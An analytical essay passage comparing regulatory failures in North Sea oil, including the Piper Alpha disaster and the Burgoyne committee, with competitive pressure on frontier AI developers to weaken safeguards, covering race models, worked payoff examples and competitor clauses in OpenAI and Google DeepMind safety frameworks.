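Carson's finding is good evidence that most of the deaths were avoidable, but it does not rule out the setting as a factor. In a Commons debate (Hansard 1980), the energy minister Hamish Gray pointed out that a platform packs together equipment that a plant on land would spread out, some of it at very high pressure, and that the crew live on top of it. An ordinary mistake can do more harm there. The setting may therefore explain part of the gap between offshore and onshore death rates, even if it caused few of the accidents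 by itself.

### Tolerance, capture and the shortage of inspectors

Carson described the regulator's part in this as "the institutionalization of tolerance". Inspectors and firms come to treat breaches of safety law as a normal part of the business. An inspector who finds a fault asks the firm to correct it, the firm expects this, and neither thinks of the breach as an offence. Even an honest and hard-working inspector can work this way, because the tolerance lies in the gaps in the law, the agency's procedures and its understanding with the firms.

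In regulatory capture, an agency starts out protecting the public and ends up serving the industry it regulates. The Department of Energy did not need to undergo this change, because the government had its own reasons for wanting oil quickly from the outset. Regulators can also come to tolerate violations when they have no interest in output, as the factory inspectors did in Carson's earlier study.

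A shortage of inspectors can also lead to few prosecutions, but hiring more would solve that problem. The North Sea had such a shortage. In a debate (Hansard, 1990), Labour's energy spokesman, Frank Dobson, asked the government to confirm that at the time of Piper Alpha it had eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations, and that nine of the 46 jobs in its safety section were vacant. The energy secretary, John Wakeham, did not dispute these figures. He said that the number of inspectors had doubled to 60 since 1980, apparently using a wider definition, and that other employers were competing for people with their skills.

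How inspectors respond to breaches is a better test of their tolerance than how many they find. Carson reported that the Department was extremely reluctant to prosecute. Understaffing may explain some of that reluctance, since prosecutions take time, so it is hard to separate from tolerance in practice. The two problems also reinforce each other, because officials who regard breaches as normal have little reason to press for more inspectors.

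Carson thought the Department concentrated on preventing catastrophes that would cripple production and paid less attention to the routine hazards that caused most worker deaths. If he was right, the regime should have been best at preventing disasters like Piper Alpha.

### The Burgoyne committee

In September 1978, as public concern about offshore deaths grew, the Labour government appointed a committee to review the Department of Energy's safety regulations. Its chairman, J. H. Burgoyne, was an independent expert on industrial safety. The other seven members included two consultants to the oil industry, the managing director of Lloyd's Register of Shipping and two trade union officials, R. Lyons and J. Miller. The committee met 40 times in a year, made 14 visits and produced 62 recommendations.

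All the members wanted one agency to oversee offshore safety instead of three government bodies with overlapping rules. The majority chose the Department's petroleum engineering division. Lyons and Miller wrote a note of dissent in favour of HSE. They argued that a department has a conflict of interest if it both sponsors an industry and polices its safety.

By the time the committee reported in 1980, the Conservatives were in power and sided with the majority. Gray told the Commons that no other part of government had inspectors with the necessary experience, and that the inspectors needed access to the Department's specialists in geology and oil reservoirs. He denied any conflict of interest and said that splitting responsibilities would be riskier. The Labour MP Tam Dalyell objected that the same specialists could advise a separate safety body. Gray answered that safety and reservoir engineering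 had to be considered together, though the experts could have done that by consulting each other, without all working for the same minister.

As an outside check under the new arrangement, the division would submit policy proposals through HSE's management board to the Health and Safety Commission, whose members included representatives of employers and unions. But the Department kept responsibility for inspections and gained four experienced inspectors from HSE. Hansard's *Offshore safety* (1981) dates the change to 16 February that year.

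Whyte's dismissal of the Burgoyne report as "little more than a stitch up" between the oil companies and the Department seems unfair, because the committee's recommendations were mostly technical and its concern about scarce expertise was reasonable. But the report did leave the Department responsible for both promoting the industry and policing it, the arrangement Carson thought most dangerous.

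Accounts differ on how far the government implemented the other recommendations. In Hansard (1982), Gray lists 46 of 70 recommendations, apparently on a different count, as implemented "in whole or in part". Dobson said in 1990, citing the public inquiry's conclusion, that virtually nothing had happened before Piper Alpha. Both accounts could be accurate, since Gray's 46 may include recommendations that were only partly implemented.

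Burgoyne's proposal for a safety committee on every installation is a clear example of delay. Whyte, Tombs and Smith report in *Offshore Safety Management in the "New Era"* that the interested parties met three times in almost eight years without a decision, mainly because they disagreed about the role of trade unions. Within days of the disaster, the Department announced that it would introduce a scheme.

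### The oil price collapse of 1986

The price of oil fell from $30 a barrel in November 1985 to $10 in April 1986, after OPEC, the exporting countries' cartel, lost control of its members' output. The major companies cut their budgets by 30% to 40%. The industry lost up to 22,000 jobs in 1986, and drilling in the British North Sea fell by 40%.

Whyte argues that cheap oil made safety worse overall, even though it reduced the cost of stopping production for a day. A company that is short of cash has less to spend on maintenance and may be more anxious to keep some income coming in. Companies limited maintenance to what they considered necessary, cut staff and lengthened working hours. Most offshore workers had short-term contracts, and one who complained might be labelled "NRB", or not required back, which could end his career in the industry.

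The injury figures give this argument some support. Whyte cites *Paying for the Piper* (Woolfson, Foster and Beck, 1996), which found that the average combined rate of deaths and serious injuries rose from 283 per 100,000 workers a year in 1980–84 to 363 in 1985–93. Piper Alpha may account for much of the increase, since Whyte mentions its exclusion from another comparison but not from this one. With a workforce of about 30,000, its 167 deaths spread over nine years would add 167 ÷ (9 × 30,000), or about 62 per 100,000 a year, which is more than three-quarters of the rise. But Whyte also cites figures showing that the number of people killed or seriously injured stayed above all earlier levels from 1985 to the end of the decade, which one disaster could not have caused. Conditions probably got worse, but how much is uncertain.

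The evidence about Piper Alpha itself is more direct. Its operator, the American company Occidental, cut the platform's maintenance programme in successive years after the oil price fell. Andy Mochan, a worker, remembered the company's line as "wait and see how the oil price goes". Jack Donaldson, a former Occidental safety officer, said that the production department's determination to keep platforms running all year round had put unbearable pressure on safety. Both men spoke to journalists after the disaster, and hindsight may have affected their memories, but they had seen the company from different positions.

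### The night of 6 July 1988

Piper Alpha stood about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen. It produced oil and gas, and separated from the gas a liquid called condensate, which was mainly propane. One of two pumps, A or B, injected the condensate into the oil pipeline while the other was on standby. *Piper Alpha* (Macleod and Richardson, 2018) reconstructs what happened, drawing on the public inquiry led by the judge Lord Cullen.

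Pump A was out of service that evening for work on its motor coupling, but the work had not started. Fitters working under a separate permit had also removed the pump's pressure relief valve, which protects the system from excess pressure. They closed the open pipe with a metal plate called a blind flange but did not test it for leaks. According to Whyte, they could not get a crane to put the valve back before the shift ended, so the job stopped for the night.

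A permit authorises a maintenance job, and it should also warn others that the equipment is not safe to use. On Piper Alpha, suspended permits went to the safety office instead of the control room, and staff there filed them by trade rather than location. The lead operators did not discuss suspended permits when shifts changed. The valve normally sat one floor above the pump and about 15 metres away. The night operators knew about the planned work on the motor, but for these reasons they would not have known that the valve was missing.

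At about 21.45 pump B stopped, and the operators could not restart it. They apparently then tried to bring pump A back into service, which would have been reasonable if the motor work had been the only job outstanding. Condensate escaped from the flange, which nobody had tightened fully. A leak of as little as 30 kilograms over thirty seconds would have been enough to cause the explosion at about 22.00. The explosion badly damaged the control room and broke a pipe in the neighbouring oil module, where a large fire started.

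The platform's fire pumps never came on. The crew had set them to manual, as they usually did when divers were in the water, because the intakes could suck a diver in. Smoke and flames then stopped the men who tried to reach the pumps and start them.

Two other platforms, Claymore and Tartan, were sending oil ashore through a pipeline that joined Piper Alpha's. A shutdown valve on Piper Alpha had apparently failed to close tightly, so some of their oil flowed back and fed the fire. The fire burned against the high-pressure gas pipelines that linked the platforms, and at about 22.20 the line from Tartan burst. Tartan began to shut down its oil production only at about 22.40, and Claymore at about 23.00. Two more gas lines burst at 22.50 and 23.20.

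The emergency plan was for helicopters to take the crew off, but within about a minute black smoke covered the landing deck. Many of the men waited in the accommodation block for instructions, and at least 81 were still inside when the block slid into the sea. Of the 226 people on board, 61 survived, most of them by ignoring the plan and climbing down or jumping. Two members of a rescue boat's crew also died.

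### What the Cullen inquiry found

Cullen's inquiry sat for 180 days, and he published his report in November 1990. Most of the physical evidence was on the seabed and none of the platform's senior managers had survived, so he could give only the most likely explanation of the leak. He was more definite about Occidental's management. He found that the permit procedure was inadequate, that people were poorly trained and did not follow it, and that nobody checked how it worked in practice. He also found that senior managers had been too easily satisfied that the platform was safe.

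An earlier accident on Piper Alpha, in September 1987, killed a rigger, Frank Sutherland, and revealed weaknesses in the permit system and shift handovers. The Department of Energy investigated, and a court convicted Occidental. In June 1988, less than two weeks before the explosion, an inspector returned to see what had changed. He had ten hours on the platform, did not examine the fire-water system or check the lifeboat and fire drills, and concluded that lessons "appear to have been learned".

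The inspector's visit seems to be mixed evidence for institutionalised tolerance. The Department had pursued the breach that killed Sutherland, and its inspector then wrongly believed that the company had dealt with the problem. Lack of time and skill explains this mistake at least as well as tolerance does. In 1990 Dobson quoted Cullen as calling the inspectors "inadequately trained, guided and led".

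Accounts differ on whether Cullen blamed the Department's double role. Whyte writes that Cullen thought the Department could not regulate safety effectively while encouraging extraction. Wakeham told the Commons that Cullen had found no evidence that the Department put production before safety, and had not based his proposal to transfer offshore safety to HSE on the question of independence. Wakeham's account of the report is probably more reliable because, although he had a department to defend, he published the report the same day and MPs could check his statement against it.

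Cullen's finding does not refute Carson, whose argument was mainly about the conditions officials worked under. An official can give safety full weight in every decision while the rules, staffing levels and timetable are set by people in a hurry. An inquiry into one disaster could examine those conditions only in part.

### How far production pressure explains the disaster

Cullen's findings on the causes of the Piper Alpha disaster concern management, communication and training. Woolfson, Foster and Beck went further and called the disaster "an inevitable outcome" of how the industry had treated its workers since the 1970s. In their view, the companies had extracted oil as fast as they liked, with a workforce too insecure to object. Other critics pointed to cost-cutting and a fear of shutting down production. Production pressure could have contributed to the disaster at several points, and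 the evidence is much better for some than for others.

Cost-cutting is a weak explanation for the leak, which came from maintenance that was under way, not from maintenance that Occidental had skipped. Sylvester-Evans (1990), in *Piper Alpha lessons for life cycle safety management*, notes that the company had planned the safety-valve work several months earlier. Whyte cites the suggestion that the fitters stopped for the night because overtime would have cost too much. That is possible, but critics are inferring it, and a change of shift and the lack of a crane are enough to explain why the fitters stopped.

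Occidental kept the platform running during the maintenance. Three days before the disaster, it took the gas-drying equipment out of service and switched to an earlier mode of operation instead of shutting down. Engineers knew that undried gas was more likely to form hydrates, ice-like solids that can block pipes, so they injected extra methanol. Nobody has shown that hydrates stopped pump B. But if Occidental had shut the platform down, nobody would have needed to restart pump A, so the decision to keep running exposed the crew to the failure of the permit system.

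The attempt to restart pump A is harder to judge. Whyte suggests that managers may have ordered it knowing that the valve was missing. Some senior offshore managers did tell the inquiry that they might have tried such a restart if the alternative was a complete shutdown. Their testimony is evidence of attitudes in the industry, but not of what anyone on Piper Alpha knew. The permit system alone explains why the operators would have thought the pump safe. They may have tried it to avoid a shutdown, and they got no warning from the paperwork.

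The critics' best evidence from the night of the Piper Alpha fire is that the Claymore and Tartan platforms kept producing. Macleod and Richardson attribute the delay in stopping to the loss of communications, but that would not have delayed a manager who was confident of his authority to stop. Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* describes crews who could see the fire but did not feel able to stop without instructions from shore, and Whyte likewise reports that Claymore's manager was waiting to hear from company headquarters.

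The delay probably mattered less than its notoriety suggests. Macleod and Richardson think that stopping the oil sooner would probably have helped, but that nobody could have emptied the gas pipelines in time. They also think the platform was doomed once the first gas pipeline burst at 22.20. Claymore and Tartan would have had to stop within the first twenty minutes to prevent that, so those minutes mattered more than the rest of the hour that Claymore took.

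Much of the death toll was due to Piper Alpha's design. The Society of Petroleum Engineers' *Process Safety* attributes the scale of the disaster mainly to the large quantity of gas in the three pipelines. The gas-processing equipment was also beside the control room and below the accommodation. This layout was partly a result of the drive for output. Occidental had built the platform to produce oil, and when it asked permission to produce more, the government agreed on condition that it export the gas instead of burning it off. The company then fitted the gas plant into the space available.

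The design proposal had assumed a peak of 250,000 barrels a day, but output reached 320,000 in 1979. The platform became so heavy that Occidental rejected structural fireproofing because it would add weight. By July 1988 production had fallen to 130,000 barrels a day, so the crew were working far below full capacity on the night of the disaster. The pressure of the 1970s, the period Carson wrote about, may have done more to shape the disaster than the cuts after 1986.

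Some of the failures had little to do with production. The crew left the fire pumps on manual to protect divers, though other platforms did this only when divers were close to the intakes. This was a poor way to manage a real danger, but it was not done to save money or time. Even if the pumps had started, scale would probably have blocked many of the spray nozzles. Occidental was replacing the fire-water pipework in stages, and tighter budgets could have slowed this work, though there is no direct evidence that they did.

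The evidence that workers feared speaking up is also mixed. Contractors employed 83% of those on board Piper Alpha, and Whyte reports that managers had failed to act on workers' warnings of gas leaks. Yet when two men complained of a smell of gas on the day of the disaster, the platform's safety officer allowed one of them to stop work, so people could sometimes halt at least a small job.

In Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Operators Assess Cullen Report's Fallout*, the merchant banker Martin Lovegrove said that the industry's emphasis was moving from getting platforms on stream and building up production to maintaining them properly. Lovegrove had no trade union case to make, but his remark supports the critics' wider point because it implies that maintenance had previously come second.

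Calling the disaster "inevitable" is still too strong. Every operator in the North Sea faced the same fall in prices and the same inspectors, and most relied on similar contract labour, but only Piper Alpha blew up in this way. Explaining why requires looking at its permit system and layout. Whyte replies that workers had expected a disaster on several other platforms first, and that only luck spared them. If so, production pressure better explains why so many platforms were vulnerable than why Piper Alpha was the one that exploded.

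## How competition can push a developer to lower its safeguards

Much of the hurry in the North Sea came from the government's finances and the companies' own budgets. Competition put less pressure on the companies, because a firm with a licence for a block of seabed was unlikely to lose the oil beneath it to a faster rival. Frontier AI developers lack this protection, so if one spends two more months on testing, a competitor may release a similar model first and win the customers.

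### Race to the bottom, haste and recklessness

In a race to the bottom, each competitor lowers its standards because its rivals have done so or might, and all of them end up with lower standards than they would have liked. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how this might start in AI. A company that cuts its testing to release sooner improves its expected position and worsens its rivals', which puts pressure on them to cut testing too. Once they have, the companies are in roughly the same competitive positions as before, but they all test less.

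A developer can also hurry for reasons unrelated to its rivals. A hasty developer might just want revenue sooner, which could be true even of a monopolist. A reckless developer knows about a serious risk and accepts it because it does not much care. One way to tell these cases from a race to the bottom is to ask whether the developer would welcome a rule that made every developer test fully. A developer caught in a race to the bottom would welcome it, because it cuts testing only to keep up with its rivals, while a hasty or reckless one would see the rule only as a delay.

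*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar separation mathematically, splitting the pressure to race into impatience, the danger that each developer imposes on others, and the contest itself. In practice the motives are hard to separate, and a developer's own explanation does not settle which one is at work, since blaming rivals is more flattering than admitting impatience.

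### Why a careful developer might give way

Competition could cause a race to the bottom if safeguards put a developer at a disadvantage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors. Anthropic, for example, first had its "Mythos-class" models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*).

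The argument also assumes that arriving earlier is worth a good deal. Writers in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, dispute this because AI competition has no finish line, rivals quickly copy the leader, and AI products have few of the network effects that let an early leader keep its market. This is a good objection to the idea that one company will win everything, but a developer may still cut its testing for a temporary lead if that lead is worth more to it than avoiding the extra risk.

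A developer may also face the danger whether or not it takes part in the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they compete to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, each firm puts a larger share into speed as more firms join the race. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected value of reaching the goal is negative. A firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe that another firm caused, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins," as Dziuda told UChicago News in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

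Finally, no developer can count on the others to hold back. If developers could trust one another, they could agree to test properly, and competition would do much less harm.

### The model in "Racing to the Precipice"

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small mathematical model of the argument in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

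Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival receives 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. A team does not mind who wins if *e* = 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it also runs an extra risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. With *n* equally placed teams, it wins 1/*n* of the time, so it loses *ε*/*n* from this added risk. The gain and loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), and if that is 1 or more, the teams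 choose complete safety. More teams or more enmity makes the race more dangerous.

When every team knows every other team's capability, a leader with a lead of *Δ* over the second team chooses a safety level of *s* = *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At full enmity (*e* = 1), the second team would give up all its precautions to win, so the leader's safety level can't exceed its lead if it is to stay ahead. With a lead of 0.3 it accepts a 70% chance of disaster, and with a lead of 1 it takes no risk.

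For teams at full enmity whose capabilities range from 0 to 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

These percentages depend on the range of capabilities chosen and are not forecasts. Surprisingly, the risk rises when teams know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team that learns it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and a leader that learns a rival is close drops precautions it would otherwise have kept.

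*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) qualifies this result. In its model, states race for a military technology, and luck means that the state with the higher score does not always win. A race is "decisive" when a small lead makes victory much more likely, and decisive races are usually more dangerous in the model. Knowing a rival's capability can reduce or increase the danger, because states that find they are far apart compete less, while those that find they are close cut their precautions drastically. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive.

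A state that does not know its rival's capabilities can also race to close a gap that does not exist. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the American belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, two developers have similar models almost ready, and each must choose between full and short testing. The winner earns 100. If they choose the same testing, each has a 50% chance of winning. If they choose differently, the one that tests less has an 80% chance. The winner then has a 5% chance of an accident after full testing, or 20% after short testing, and an accident costs it 100.

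Winning is worth 100 − 0.05 × 100 = 95 after full testing and 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 80 after short testing. Multiplying by the chance of winning gives a developer's expected payoff:

| | Rival tests fully | Rival cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests fully | 47.5 | 19 |
| Developer cuts testing | 64 | 40 |

Cutting safeguards gives a developer a higher payoff in both columns, so both developers cut them. Each ends up with 40 when it could have had 47.5, and the chance of an accident rises from 5% to 20%.

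Neither developer is reckless, since each would test fully if it had no rival (95 is more than 80). The British critics stressed that employers could leave their workers to bear most of the cost of an accident. The developers in this example bear the whole cost themselves and still cut their testing. If an accident also cost the public 1,000, the race would add 0.15 × 1,000 = 150 to the public's expected loss, and the developers would have no financial reason to consider it.

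The result depends on the numbers assumed. Suppose that cutting gives only a 0.55 chance of winning against a rival that tests fully. Cutting against that rival then yields 0.55 × 80 = 44, less than the 47.5 from full testing. Against a rival that cuts, full testing yields 0.45 × 95 = 42.75, more than the 40 from cutting. Full testing is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does.

The same happens if the speed advantage stays at 0.8 but an accident costs the winner 400. Winning is then worth 80 after full testing and only 20 after short testing. If its rival tests fully, a developer can expect 40 from full testing and 16 from short testing. If its rival cuts testing short, it can expect 16 and 10. The Robens committee wanted this change in incentives when it suggested charging employers according to their claims record.

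With a loss of 300, each developer does best to copy whatever it expects its rival to do. If the rival tests fully, a developer earns 42.5 by testing fully and 32 by cutting back. If the rival cuts back, the developer earns 17 by testing fully and 20 by cutting back. Two developers could therefore both test fully without any outside rule, but they could also both cut back because each suspects the other will.

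### Trust and what rivals can see

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find much the same division in a model where two firms each decide when to stop advancing. When the danger is low compared with the profits, a firm wants to continue whatever its rival does. When the danger is high, it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops too.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that he would prefer that, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. A chief executive can say this without committing to anything, so the exchange is only weak evidence of what either company would do.

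In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms that have little trust in each other's good sense race until disaster strikes, even though both would rather stop. At an intermediate level of trust, they may either stop at once or race until disaster strikes. It helps if each firm can quickly see when the other has stopped, although some extra transparency can backfire because a firm may then wait for its rival to stop first. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest models for a while, since a firm that abandons it can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

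The two models involve different kinds of knowledge, which may explain why more knowledge increases the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model but not in Fudenberg and Koh's. In the first, teams learn how capable their rivals are and then choose a safety level once. In the second, firms see what their rivals are doing and can respond. A developer that publishes impressive test results may therefore make the race more dangerous, while one that lets outsiders confirm it has paused may make it less so.

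A safety warning can give competitors reasons both to speed up and to slow down. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) considers a developer that publishes evidence of a dangerous capability. Such capabilities turn up more often in advanced projects, so competitors learn that the developer has probably made progress, which may encourage them to hurry. They also learn that hurrying is more dangerous than they thought. Which effect is stronger depends on how much they expect to gain by catching up.

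Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that an advantage to being first can lead firms to release products too early, but that competition can also lead a firm to delay a release so that it can learn from its rivals' experience.

These results are all about imaginary firms. There is little direct evidence of how people behave in such a race, but in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired about 340 people to play one. In each round, a player chose a safe move of one step or an unsafe move of one and a half steps, which also paid more right away. Unsafe moves raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

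The experiment did not support the researchers' main predictions. Players who faced a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those who faced 60%, and people's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In a later search for other patterns, the researchers found that an opponent's unsafe move nearly doubled the odds that a player would make one in the next round. The effect of falling behind was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses, so the evidence for it is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Patterns found after planned tests have failed need to be replicated, and players in a short game, unlike developers, do not answer to engineers or customers. Still, the response to an opponent's unsafe move is what one would expect from the race argument.

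### The race to the top

Amodei accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, but believes the market can also work the other way. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) defines a "race to the top" as one in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and uses "market-like forces" to make the rest of the industry adopt them. His main evidence comes from recruitment. He asks people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

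The worked example shows roughly how strong this effect would have to be. Suppose that when only one developer tests fully, it gains recruits and customers worth *R* from the other. A developer that cuts testing while its rival tests fully then gets 64 − *R*, and one that tests fully while its rival cuts gets 19 + *R*. If *R* is more than 21, full testing is the better choice whatever the rival does. The recruits and customers who move would have to be worth about a fifth of the whole prize, which is a lot but not absurd in an industry that competes hard for a small number of researchers.

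Amodei gives no figures to show whether the effect is this large, and he has an obvious interest in believing that it is. Some of his other evidence counts against this. In October 2026 he listed nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost to Anthropic, including the delay to Mythos. Constantin also reports him saying that rivals sometimes use the strictness of Anthropic's biological safeguards as a selling point against it. The list is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes pay for safety, but those decisions would not have been costly if the market had fully rewarded them.

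The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the recruitment effect but questions how much can be inferred from it. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name whichever practice they think will please the company, which would give other companies a false impression of what recruits want.

His larger objection is that by building the most capable models, Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He thinks even the best of those practices are far from adequate. Amodei concedes much of this. He writes that being ahead "accelerates the field", and that the race to the top works better for the leading company but still works to some extent for others. If so, a developer could give up some speed and keep part of its good influence on other companies.

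In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI criticizes Anthropic for, among other things, saying that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled this better. *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, November 2026) reported one group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before.

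Developers can also become less cautious when they believe their own influence is good. Shaya Zarkesh, who led an internal research infrastructure team at Anthropic before leaving in 2026, thinks this has happened there. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), he argues that people who believe the world is better off with Anthropic ahead find it easier to justify compromises that keep it ahead. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on AI capabilities at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see advancing it as desirable. Zarkesh is only one former employee, and a company can change its strategy for good reasons, but his account fits the race argument better than it fits an explanation based on greed.

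In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, the safety researcher Nate Soares (writing as So8res, 2026) accepts for the sake of argument that a company might be justified in racing more safely than its competitors. But he argues that anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that make the race seem necessary.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe another way for a careful company to influence other companies, which does not depend on recruits or customers. If it can convincingly commit to moving slowly, its competitors have less reason to hurry and should slow down too. But a company that can rewrite its own safety policy may struggle to convince anyone.

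### Undercutting in Britain and across borders

British employers faced a milder version of the same problem. A builder who paid for proper scaffolding could lose a contract to one who did not. The Robens committee recognised this danger, and the 1974 Act reduced it by placing the same general duties on every employer in Great Britain. A precaution is no less "reasonably practicable" because a competitor spends less, since the competitor's lower spending does not reduce the risk.

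A law that applies to every firm removes the advantage of undercutting only if careless firms expect to be penalised. In the worked example, an expected penalty of more than 21 for short testing would make full testing the better choice for both developers. But if inspectors prosecuted only 1.5% of offences, the rate in Carson's factory study, the penalty for each prosecution would have to exceed 21 ÷ 0.015 = 1,400, or fourteen times the prize. The prohibition notices introduced in 1974 could be a stronger deterrent, because an inspector who stops the work takes away the time the firm gained by skipping precautions.

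No single legislature can impose such a duty on all the main competitors in AI. A government can set conditions for any model sold in its own market, but it has much less control over what a foreign developer builds or releases for anyone to download. In October 2026 Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had models of this class.

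Some British manufacturers had foreign competitors too, so the difference is partly one of degree. But builders and shops competed mainly with businesses subject to the same law, and the oil companies could not move North Sea production to a country with weaker rules.

International rivalry may also raise what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. Anthropic has written that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment." Few British employers are likely to have felt as strongly about losing a contract. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of competition between states, hostility affects whether a country takes risks. A country that has fallen behind and is only moderately hostile to the leader does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

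Foreign competition is a weaker excuse for lowering safeguards than it first appears. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are American companies and among each other's closest rivals, so a US law alone could remove much of the pressure between them. The AI Futures Project argues in *How to pace the US frontier* that an American slowdown would also slow Chinese companies, because they would have less capable American models to draw on. It is uncertain how much Chinese companies depend on those models, but the more they do, the less of their lead American companies would lose by slowing down.

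Lawfare quotes Amodei calling for government action to "bind everyone". Critics suspect that established companies want rules to protect their profits. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues offer a less cynical explanation that does not require altruism. They suggest that a company may want a rule to relieve the pressure to match its rivals. Without such a rule, a company can cite the same pressure to justify weaker promises. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development, and Semafor reports that an executive explained the decision partly by saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

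## Clauses that tie safeguards to what competitors do

Some frontier developers' safety policies include competitor clauses, which make a developer's safeguards depend on what other developers do. These clauses can take two forms. A permissive clause lets a developer weaken its safeguards if a rival is careless. A conditional duty requires a developer to adopt strong safeguards, or to wait until it has them, but only if its rivals are also careful or are far behind.

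Either form lets a developer do less if a careless rival is close behind. When nobody knows how careful the rival is, a developer with a permissive clause must keep its safeguards, because it cannot show that the rival is careless. But a developer with a conditional duty may go ahead, because it cannot show that the rival is careful.

### OpenAI's permission to weaken safeguards

Section 4.3 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework concerns marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists, given the other models available. OpenAI considers the possibility that another developer will build or release a model with High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards. The world might then be so much more dangerous that OpenAI's own safeguards could do little about it. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires, on three conditions:

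1. OpenAI judges that the change does not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

This is narrower than the one-line version that Fortune (2025) quoted, in which OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may adjust them only in the capability area concerned, so a rival's weak safeguards on biology would not justify weaker protection against cyberattacks. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, so it would have to strengthen them again if the rival improved its own.

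OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions, and it does not define "rigorously" or "meaningfully". Outsiders could check the public acknowledgement and, if OpenAI shared enough information, the comparison with the rival. They would find it much harder to check a judgement about the overall risk to the world.

OpenAI also considers rivals' conduct under section 4.2, where none of these conditions apply. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it takes account of the "baseline risk from other deployments". It reviews other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds and any public evidence of their safeguards. If the group accepted somewhat weaker safeguards from the start because of this baseline risk, OpenAI would not be lowering a requirement, so it might not have to make the announcement that section 4.3 requires. OpenAI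 does promise to publish its reasons for major deployment decisions, which might reveal the comparison.

OpenAI's High threshold for biology uses a fixed 2021 baseline, so a careless competitor's model released in 2026 cannot stop OpenAI's model from reaching the threshold, though it can still affect what OpenAI does next.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains a looser permissive clause. When a model reaches a threshold for misuse, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It considers, among other things, the capabilities and safeguards of other publicly available models. According to the framework, the marginal risk of releasing the company's own model "is likely low" if, for example, those other models are similarly capable and have few safeguards.

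Google DeepMind uses a similar comparison for security against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It recommends a security level for each threshold, but may accept another level as adequate if it matches or exceeds the security other developers apply to similar models. The company does not say whether it would compare itself with the most careful developers, the average or the least careful.

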